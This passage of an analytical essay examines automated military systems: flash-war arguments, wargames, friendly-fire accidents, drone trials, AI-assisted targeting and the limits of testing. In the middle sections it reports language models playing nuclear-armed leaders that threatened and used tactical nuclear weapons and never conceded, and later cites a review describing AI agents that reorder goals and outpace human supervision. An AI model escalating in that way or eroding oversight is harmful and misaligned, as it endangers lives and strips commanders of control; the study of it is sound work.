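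A pause works in a market because it applies to everyone at once. Orders also pass through exchanges, whose operators can watch the whole interaction and reconstruct it later. In a war, each side has only its own sensors, and Scharre writes that there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". If A pauses alone for five minutes, B may use that time to attack. The people who write the rules for A's software know this, so they have a reason to make any pause short or leave it out.

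Mistakes in war are also harder to undo than the bookseller's $23 million price, which was corrected in a day. Some, such as sinking a ship, can't be undone.

### The flash-war argument

A flash war would be a conflict that automated systems start or widen before leaders can decide whether they want it. Scharre, like Vignard, compares it to the 2010 crash. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises fears in the wider literature that fast autonomous weapons could inadvertently escalate a fight and that planners could rely on brittle recommendations from opaque software. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that several new technologies give leaders less time to decide and confront them with situations they didn't expect, which makes misjudgement more likely.

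The argument holds only if both sides have handed some reactions to machines, each side's machines respond to the other's reactions, and the combined response grows faster than the people in charge can control it. The alert example shows that these conditions can produce runaway escalation, but not how often real forces would meet them. There is no known flash war to study, so researchers have turned to games.

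### RAND's game

RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, built a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their machines and used that choice to signal resolve.

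The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

A single game is thin evidence for a flash war, and RAND calls the report exploratory. The game uses no real weapons, so the machines behave as the people running it think they would. If those people expect fast machines to escalate, the game will probably show escalation. It is more convincing evidence of how people use such machines. When people choose to give the machines more autonomy to look determined, they remove the pause that might have stopped a loop of machines reacting to one another.

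### Language models as players

Later studies used language models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros examined nearly 32,000 model decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them.

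Payne's 2026 experiment resembles a crisis more closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and separately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

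In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

A scenario that tested an alliance went very differently with different players. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

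| Players | Highest level either side reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |

Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have revealed little about a crisis with Claude. But GPT-5.2's own moves in this scenario never went above 250, so much of the difference came from adding a more aggressive player, not from the two players escalating in response to each other. Each row is also based on just one game.

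Time pressure seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios. Accidents mattered most near the top of the escalation scale. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action and a simulated accident had escalated it. The opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was accidental. To address this problem, CNAS (2024) recommends ways for a country to signal that it has lost control of an uncrewed system.

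*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. The models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, described their moves freely, and set their own aims. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, who work at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest that the structure of a game may cause escalation that others have blamed on the models or their training data.

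They ran only three cases, a few times each, and they say they can't tell whether the free choice of moves or the missing goal made the difference. They also cite Payne for tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but in Payne's results 95% is the share of games with nuclear signalling on both sides. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in a smaller share of games, although the share in which at least one player used them could be higher than any single model's rate.

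More games with the same model won't settle this, because every copy has the same biases. Some of what looks like strategy may also be the model repeating history. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the format of the moves. That seems like the right experiment, and it should take few resources to run.

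Even a clear answer would leave the question of speed open. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or some 2,400 per turn, so they were not reacting in a split second. The experiment is relevant to AI advisers in a headquarters, where a leader might act slowly on bad advice, but it provides very little evidence about how a jammer and a radar would react to each other.

### Reasons a loop might stay small

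Commanders can stop a machine from starting a shooting war, however fast it reacts, by denying it permission to fire. They can let software change radio channels by itself, for example, while keeping missiles under human control. But commanders, like the players in RAND's game, may not want to withhold that authority. Payne cites a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggests that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over it.

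Physical forces also move slowly and run out, which is a serious objection to the idea that armies could fight a whole war in seconds. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 16 minutes to cover the forty kilometres in the example. If each side had to wait for the other's drones to arrive before responding, sixty exchanges would take 32 hours. A hundredfold increase on twelve drones is 1,200, nearly as many one-way attack drones as US Central Command received in 2026, and the brigade would run out long before reaching that number.

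It applies much less to jamming, radar and cyber operations, which can go through many rounds while the drones are still in the air. The danger in a combined system is that a fast exchange of signals or code triggers the launch of slower weapons. Sixty exchanges in a minute might end with one launch order, and people might then have only the weapon's flight time to cancel it, if the weapon can still receive the message.

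Losing machines may also provoke less anger than losing people. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the US military research organisation CNA, argues that the absence of casualties reduces pressure to retaliate and removes the need for a rescue mission. It adds that openly used uncrewed systems may provoke a response more readily, and that a country may still act to recover or destroy a valuable machine. RAND's game designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. In their game the fighting went on until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". Even if countries do show restraint over lost machines, that restraint could give a fight time to grow.

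Trinkunas and Lin observe that cyber operations, drones and long-range precision weapons have not so far led to nuclear escalation in the war in Ukraine, though they think it too early to draw a firm lesson. They also list ways the same technologies could calm a crisis, such as satellites that give leaders more warning and software that helps them distinguish real signals from noise. However, the war is a poor test of the flash-war argument, which assumes there is no human in the loop, because much of the drone fighting in Ukraine still involves a pilot or an officer.

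## What do accidents, field trials and recent wars show?

No flash war has happened, but automated weapons have killed the wrong people several times. Official inquiries have documented some of these accidents fairly thoroughly. The best documented involve the US Army's Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army engineering psychologist. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly jets and airliners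 also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step, and the Army came to trust the mode too much.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. A second check, identification friend or foe, should have caught the error. In this check, the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it, but the Tornado's transponder failed to identify the aircraft. The rules allowed the crew to engage an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). The battery fired, killing both airmen. New Lines Magazine's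 *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that, according to later inquiries, the Patriot crew apparently lacked both training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that three things had to be true before a missile could leave. If each is 1 when true and 0 when false:

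fire = automatic mode × track classified as a missile × launcher ready

In early April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The batteries were in automatic mode, so only the launchers' standby status prevented them from firing. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker, which guided the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F-18. The missile killed the pilot.

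An Army board thought the officer should have aborted the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without Air Force permission, even in self-defence. Permission usually takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the two accidents effectively removed Patriot from the war.

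Analysts disagree on the number of accidents. Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding counts three incidents in 12, or 25%, because he includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt. Both percentages are shares of engagements. The share of friendly flights through Patriot's coverage that ended in a shootdown would be far smaller.

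### A clock and a display

Patriot had already failed in the opposite way. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery didn't intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error. Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each tick. The battery had been running for around 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, according to GAO's investigation in 1992:

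3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. Specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction. Ding reports that they gave it low priority because they didn't expect any crew to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar.

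The false report has at least two possible explanations, which imply different remedies. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper, and some may have mistaken the falling distance for a falling altitude. Alternatively, Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another ship, the USS Sides, and reused the old number for a US aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have heard, accurately, that the aircraft was descending.

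### Ding's case against complexity

Ding argues that accidents like these come mainly from how armed forces buy and develop software. Perrow's theory and the work on high-reliability organisations focus on what happens once a system is in service. By then, Ding says, the important choices were made many years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage.

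Ding mainly criticises the waterfall model, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in that order. Operators see the software only near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. This causes accidents in three ways. Displays may not suit people in combat. Developers may not learn how crews will use the system, as with the computer that ran for 100 hours. And when a test reveals a danger, the programme may deliver the system anyway.

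To distinguish between the theories, Ding looks for known faults that came from development, didn't add complexity, and wouldn't have disappeared with better training. The Patriot clock error at Dhahran is an almost perfect example. An engineer could correct it without understanding the rest of the system.

The Tornado case also largely supports him. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The weakness in identification friend or foe had also appeared in training exercises, and a Pentagon advisory panel said in 2005 that it was puzzled that no one had fixed it. Still, it took several failures at once to kill the two airmen, which is consistent with Perrow's theory.

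The evidence on the Vincennes is mixed. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had used similar systems in Vietnam, remembers screaming at his boss as he pushed for the missing altitude indicator. That supports Ding, though it's one person's recollection. But if the track number changed as described, the problem was an interaction between two ships' systems. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger and added an alert. That is probably true, but the same could be said of nearly any interaction once someone has found it.

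The F-18 accident is the hardest case for Ding, and he concedes that the false track was a relatively unpredictable interaction. He says little about the standby order, which seems to me more revealing. Commanders added it as a safeguard in response to the first accident, and within about ten days it had combined with automatic mode to help cause the second. Perrow warned that safeguards can contribute to accidents in this way. But the order wasn't hard to understand, and an hour's rehearsal with the batteries in automatic mode might have exposed the problem.

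To his credit, Ding chose accidents that others had used to support the rival theories. He adds the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over the steering and confused them about who controlled which propeller. The Navy's own experts on such controls had no part in the design.

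But Ding's sample can't show that the waterfall model raises the accident rate, because he doesn't compare these systems with accident-free ones that contractors built the same way. His one contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, for which the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software it had developed in repeated rounds with users. When the program struggled with the load, engineers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a mistake would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

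He also does not reject Perrow. A bad development process, he writes, can be the reason that an armed force ends up with a complex and tightly coupled system. On this view the two explanations apply at different times, and the practical question is whether somebody could have easily found the fault before the accident. Somebody could have in the Dhahran, Tornado and McCain cases, but this is much less clear for the radar interference that led to the F-18's loss.

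### Jamming in Alaska

None of those systems used machine learning. The newer evidence comes mostly from trials, where fewer people get hurt but the causes are often harder to establish because no inquiry follows.

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, tested two long-range attack drones near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. Over four days, officials jammed the drones' navigation and communications to see whether they could still find, follow and hit a target. Defense News, which sent a reporter, described poor results. On the second day the Red Dragon, made by AV, repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and then crashed into a hill. The Sender, made by Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end of the tests, both drones had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets.

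Jamming alone probably doesn't explain this, because AV designed the Red Dragon to navigate without satellites, and losing the satellite signal shouldn't have been enough to stop it. The official in charge, Trent Emeneker, declined to name a cause before his team had analysed the data, but he mentioned the interaction between jamming and software bugs. The published account doesn't give the number of flights, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

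The makers of two other drones in the same project are Ukrainian and didn't go to Alaska. One had already met its contractual testing requirements at home. The visible results therefore cover only half of the project's drones, and the other half may be better.

### Drone boats that collided

A few weeks later, the US Navy tested drone boats from rival companies off California. One stalled, and another ran into its side and went over the deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters reported both incidents in August 2025 and attributed them to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separately supplied autonomy software.

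If that is right, the case of the boats resembles that of the two drones and the farm lorry more than anything in Alaska does, because the trouble arose partly from the connection between two suppliers' products. It would also be an ordinary integration fault that engineers could look for in harbour. The reports don't show that a learned model made a wrong choice.

### Ten days in the Mojave

Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in California from 20 to 29 July 2026, was a much larger trial. The US Army tested Next Generation Command and Control, its new network for sharing data and planning operations, against a unit that played the Chinese army. About 9,700 troops took part, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*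 reports that they included British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand forces and tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit.

The heat caused much of the trouble. A senior general spoke of about 43°C, and one newspaper reported a peak of 50.5°C. An Anduril drone had to land because it overheated. Operators of a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions, a small American company, had to wait for its battery to charge and then needed another ten minutes to launch it. Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of that size in under a minute. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), which also relies on American reports, adds that servers overheated and that digital maps weren't always available.

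Some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data, so soldiers laid wet T-shirts over the antennas. In Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), the division's commander said this cooled them enough to work, but Kommersant says the T-shirts didn't save the equipment. The commander was there, but he was also defending the Army's decision to buy cheap commercial equipment first. One of the generals responsible asked what soldiers could do for themselves "before we go spend quadruple the cost" on tougher versions.

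An overheated satellite terminal is an ordinary fault, but heat can also lead to a common-cause failure by disabling the terminal, the server and the drone's battery on the same afternoon.

Hills and jamming caused other losses. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days with the troops, describes drones that lost contact behind ridges. Scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna uphill, which risked exposing their position. Jamming disturbed the video until the operators flew the drones higher. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a larger drone, a Shadow, kept its link when the opposing force tried to disrupt it.

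There were successes too. In the simulated battle, one platoon with a single armoured vehicle left used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles while staying hidden. The drones also let scouts see farther. But a drone system and its batteries are heavy, and scouts who tried to carry 11 batteries to an observation post soon settled on two. Testing the drone by itself wouldn't have revealed that limit, because it depends on what else the soldiers have to carry.

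Users and makers disagreed about some of the failures. A soldier reported that a Teledyne drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second lag. The company questioned this and said that operators had received very little training. The Army had kept contractors out of the training area so that soldiers had to manage alone. This made the exercise more realistic but made it harder to tell operator error from a defect.

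It's also unclear how much of the exercise tested a combined system. Anduril said that its Bolt-M drone was connected to the new network, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said either that their drones weren't connected or that they didn't know. The Journal reported that soldiers used the drones for limited periods and didn't make full use of their autonomy or of the AI tools. Many of the failures in the desert therefore involved radios, batteries or drones under manual control.

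The clearest automated decision that officials described was defensive. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application on the command network and quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. The article does not report whether this stopped an intruder or cut off a harmless program that users may have needed.

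Officials said that sharing data through the command system cut the time needed to plan missions and inform the troops by two thirds. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) quotes a similar claim about moving forces faster, alongside the connection and heat problems. These claims are plausible, since a shared map reduces the need for phone calls. But they come from the system's sponsors, and they cover only how fast the staff produced a plan and passed it on, with no figure for how often the plan was right.

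Senior leaders called the exercise a success the day it ended, while the Army's test command was still working on its results. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that parts of the system would go to more units but others might not continue.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s within minutes. Nobody died. Both governments acknowledged that it was friendly fire.

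Little else was settled when New Lines Magazine wrote about the incident four days later. Most observers blamed a Patriot battery under Kuwaiti control, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. If the sources were right, a pilot probably fired at the aircraft, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 are the wrong comparison. It was also unknown whether the F-15s' transponders had failed to reply or whether a person or system on the Kuwaiti side had missed the reply.

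The magazine's headline linked the loss to the dangers of AI, but its article contains no evidence that machine learning played any part and lists software, human error or both as what might have caused it. Patriot's automatic mode long predates current AI, so even proof that a Patriot fired wouldn't establish that a learned model had failed. Three losses in minutes suggest that one mistake was repeated before anybody could correct it. Either a battery in automatic mode or a single pilot who misidentified the aircraft could produce that result.

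### Targets in Iran

The evidence that the US military used AI in the war with Iran is much stronger, but sources directly conflict over how much it did. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also cites Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other work led by people. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said.

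Some of the disagreement may be about words. Suppose analysts identified a missile depot in 2024 and stored its coordinates. In 2026 an officer asks a language model to list every stored missile site within range, ranked by urgency, and the depot appears on the list. One person could reasonably say that AI generated this target, and another that analysts developed it. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a similar use in an exercise in Morocco, where staff used Claude to query Maven's data in plain English. An officer there said that a decision took three minutes when it might once have taken two or three hours.

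This reading doesn't fully reconcile the accounts and could be wrong. Michael had a reason to play down AI, since he had just declined to discuss a strike on a school before the same audience. Advocates and critics of AI both have reasons to quote the largest number. Settling the dispute would require records of who or what first proposed each target and what a person checked before the strike, but no such records are public.

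The pace of targeting doesn't show whether people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but if 100 analysts shared the work evenly round the clock, each would have 2.4 hours per target. The published figures don't include the number of analysts.

They also do not include an error rate. According to War on the Rocks, the latest public test results for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts in the same evaluations. Those tests took place about two years before the war and measured only the identification of objects, which is one step towards choosing a target. The 40% error rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the 13,000 strikes were mistaken.

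### The strike on a girls' school

In February 2026 a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school that the United States had mistaken for a military target. It killed more than 100 people, dozens of them children. Hindustan Times reports that planning for the strike involved an AI targeting system and that the United States has not released the findings of its investigation.

AI was involved in the planning, but no public evidence shows whether it contributed to the mistake. At least four different errors would fit the known facts. A database might have held an outdated record from when the school was a military building. Recognition software might have mislabelled the building. A language model might have summarised several reports and left out a doubt that one of them contained. Or the software might have flagged the school correctly, and a person might have missed or overridden the warning.

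Only the second and third would be failures of machine learning. In the first, the software would have passed on someone else's error, perhaps faster and with more apparent authority than a paper file. Investigators could tell the cases apart from the stored record, the images and a log of each change. People who cite the strike as proof that AI targeting kills civilians, and people who say that AI had nothing to do with it, are both making assumptions about what those records contain.

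### Drones lost around Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced by far the largest number of drone losses, most of which have not been individually investigated. RUSI researchers estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million drones in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so its losses must now be much higher.

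Jamming and false navigation signals also send drones to places that neither side chose. After a Russian attack with 188 drones in November 2024, Ukraine's air force said that it had shot down 76, had lost track of roughly 95, and had seen five fly towards Belarus. It credited electronic warfare for most of the disappearances, which is probably right because Ukraine was known to be using it heavily. But Russia also mixes cheap decoys into its attacks, and some of the lost drones may have been decoys that ran out of fuel. False satellite signals are a good explanation for the five that flew towards Belarus, though the air force's count doesn't rule out a navigation fault.

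Both armies have responded with drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers can't disrupt. The fibre adds weight and can snag on trees, drawbacks the armies would be unlikely to accept if jamming were a minor problem. The losses are strong evidence that attacks on signals work in war, but they provide very little evidence about learned recognisers, because most of the drones had a human pilot or followed a fixed route.

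### Sorting the cases by cause

Five types of cause cover these cases reasonably well. A component fault means one part did the wrong thing on its own. Environment covers heat, hills and weather. Interaction means the parts produced a bad result together, although each did what its designers intended. Attack covers jamming and deception by an enemy, or by testers who imitate one. Human use covers training, orders and misread displays. For each case, the table lists the cause that the public evidence best supports, followed by other likely contributors.

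| Case | Best-supported cause | Other likely contributors | Role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human use | Poor display; possibly interaction | None |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Component fault | Human use | None |
| Tornado, 2003 | Component fault | Human use | None |
| F-18, 2003 | Interaction | Human use | None |
| Alaska drones, 2025 | Attack (simulated) | Software faults not ruled out | Unknown |
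| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Interaction | Component fault, human use | Unknown |
| Capstone 6, 2026 | Environment | Attack (simulated), human use | No failure established |
| F-15s over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Girls' school, 2026 | Wrong identification, source unknown | Unknown | AI used in planning; effect unknown |
| Drones around Ukraine | Attack | Environment, component faults | Mostly none |

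Other people could reasonably fill in several rows differently. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built the combat system. Investigators who start with the captain will tend to find human error, while those who start with the contractor will find a bad display. Ding says that military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, so the boards tend not to examine the design at all.

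Interaction is the best-supported cause in only two of the ten rows, and one of those depends on press reports. This gives some support to Ding and weakens the idea that complexity causes most failures. But the ten cases aren't a representative sample. One row covers a single collision while another covers thousands of lost drones, and the table includes only cases that somebody found out about.

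### Why the count is unreliable

Reporting can distort the mix of causes even if every published finding is correct. Suppose an armed force has 50 accidents, 30 from component faults and 20 from interactions. A broken part is easy to find and describe, so investigators publish a cause for 60% of the first group. Interactions take longer to trace and may reveal how secret systems connect, so they publish a cause for 15% of the second:

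30 × 0.60 = 18 published component faults

20 × 0.15 = 3 published interactions

The true ratio is 1.5 to 1, but the public record would show 6 to 1. The record could also be biased in the opposite direction, because a strange interaction is more newsworthy than a flat battery. Nobody outside the armed forces knows which effect is stronger.

Successes are just as hard to count. A company that passes a trial will probably announce it, but a force that uses a new cyber tool successfully will usually say nothing, because the enemy would learn from it. Journalists saw the Alaska failures because officials invited them, but reporters don't attend most trials.

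The most useful missing records are probably those of near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the 1991 war that Patriot's automatic mode had nearly fired on friendly aircraft, and says that later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, so a list of shootdowns would leave those reports out. Anyone who used such a list to judge automatic mode on 22 March 2003 would have found no friendly aircraft on it.

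## How much can testing establish before such a system is used?

A clean record can also come from a test range, where testers count every mission. Suppose the brigade's drones fly 300 missions there without a failure. Their failure rate could still be above zero, because a fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 missions has about a 75% chance of not appearing in 300.

If each mission has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of 300 successes in a row is:

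(1 − p)³⁰⁰

That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, and it is smaller still at higher failure rates, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound shrinks slowly with more testing. To bring it down to one failure in 10,000, the drones would have to fly about 30,000 missions without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

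The missions also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If the 300 missions were 25 outings by the same twelve drones, heat or a bad map could make all twelve fail together. In the worst case, there are only 25 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%.

### When the enemy sets the conditions

The 1% bound holds only if use resembles the trials, because the overall failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs. The enemy in a war chooses many of the weights that testers set on a test range. The figures below are invented.

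| Condition | Failure rate | Share of test missions | Share of wartime missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signals | 0.2% | 90% | 10% |
| Jamming | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| Slowly drifting false position | 60% | 1% | 60% |

On the range: 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 1%

In the war: 0.10 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.60 × 60% ≈ 37%

The drone is the same in both cases, but the enemy found the condition it handles worst and produced that condition as often as possible. Testers can guard against this by reporting a separate failure rate for each condition, but showing that each rate is below 1% would then take about 300 missions per condition without a failure. Separate rates also help only against attacks that someone thought to include in the tests.

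A software update raises a similar problem, because the 300 missions are evidence about the version that flew them. If the software follows written rules, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the fuel display can't affect navigation, and keep the old results. But retraining the target recogniser may change every stored number in the network. The new version may well be better on average, but without an argument for carrying the old results over, testers have to start counting clean missions from zero again.

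### A million configurations, a few dozen tests

Take the ten components of the drone group and give each of them four states. The satellite receiver, for example, might be working normally, jammed, receiving false signals or switched off. The number of possible configurations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At ten missions a day, testing them all would take about 287 years.

Testers need far fewer missions if they only want to see every pair of states together at least once, an approach engineers call combinatorial testing. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of states, which makes 720 in total. Each mission puts all ten components in some state, so it covers 45 of the 720, and at least 720 / 45 = 16 missions are necessary. Real designs need more than 16 because they repeat some combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen missions are enough.

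Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a fault. In the best-known study, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed failure reports from several kinds of conventional software. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six. This is encouraging, but a set of 30 missions that covers every pair has only about a 38% chance of including a particular combination of three states, and under a 1% chance of including a particular combination of six.

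Learned components may not follow this pattern. No tester would list the million tiny pixel changes in the altered-image example as separate states, and testing them in pairs would reveal nothing. Richard and colleagues write that nobody has shown that faults in teams of AI agents usually involve only a few factors. The idea has been tested least for how the agents are connected, which is one of the main things a tester would want to vary.

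An adaptive opponent adds a further difficulty, because it searches for the combinations that the testers left out. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied failures that developers and users had reported, not ones that an enemy had searched for. Flying 30 missions leaves most of the 1,048,576 configurations untested.

### What testers take for granted

An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for that claim, and an argument linking the two. In the drone example, the claim is that fewer than 1% of wartime missions will fail, the evidence is 300 successes, and the argument is that wartime conditions will resemble those on the test range. Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part when the system uses AI agents. Completing every required test can still leave little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

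They reached this conclusion by screening 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 test practices from these documents, including methods, metrics and required procedures, and asked what each one assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | Why an AI agent weakens it |
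|---|---|
| They can describe the relevant behaviour in advance and sort it into groups | It constructs new actions as it works |
| They can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The tools and systems it connects to stay the same | It may gain tools, data feeds or partner agents after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences can grow |
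| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its stored memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| Its goal stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange outputs that no specification defines |
| A person can supervise it | It can leave people too little time or understanding to step in |

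To avoid testing every case, testers group similar cases and test a sample from each group. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main attack, and the agent would move it away an hour before the attack starts. Both moves are unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in the same group and test only the harmless one.

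An agent's memory can also make its test results out of date. An agent that maintains a map of enemy ships passes its conclusions from one watch to the next, mixed in with the original observations. After a month it may behave differently from the agent that passed the test, yet its version number hasn't changed and no procedure requires a retest. Engineers could freeze the memory, but then the agent couldn't keep the continuous record it is meant to provide.

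The 300-mission calculation assumes that errors in successive runs are independent. If they are related, perhaps because the agent remembers earlier runs, the usual formulas give an upper bound on the error rate that is too low.

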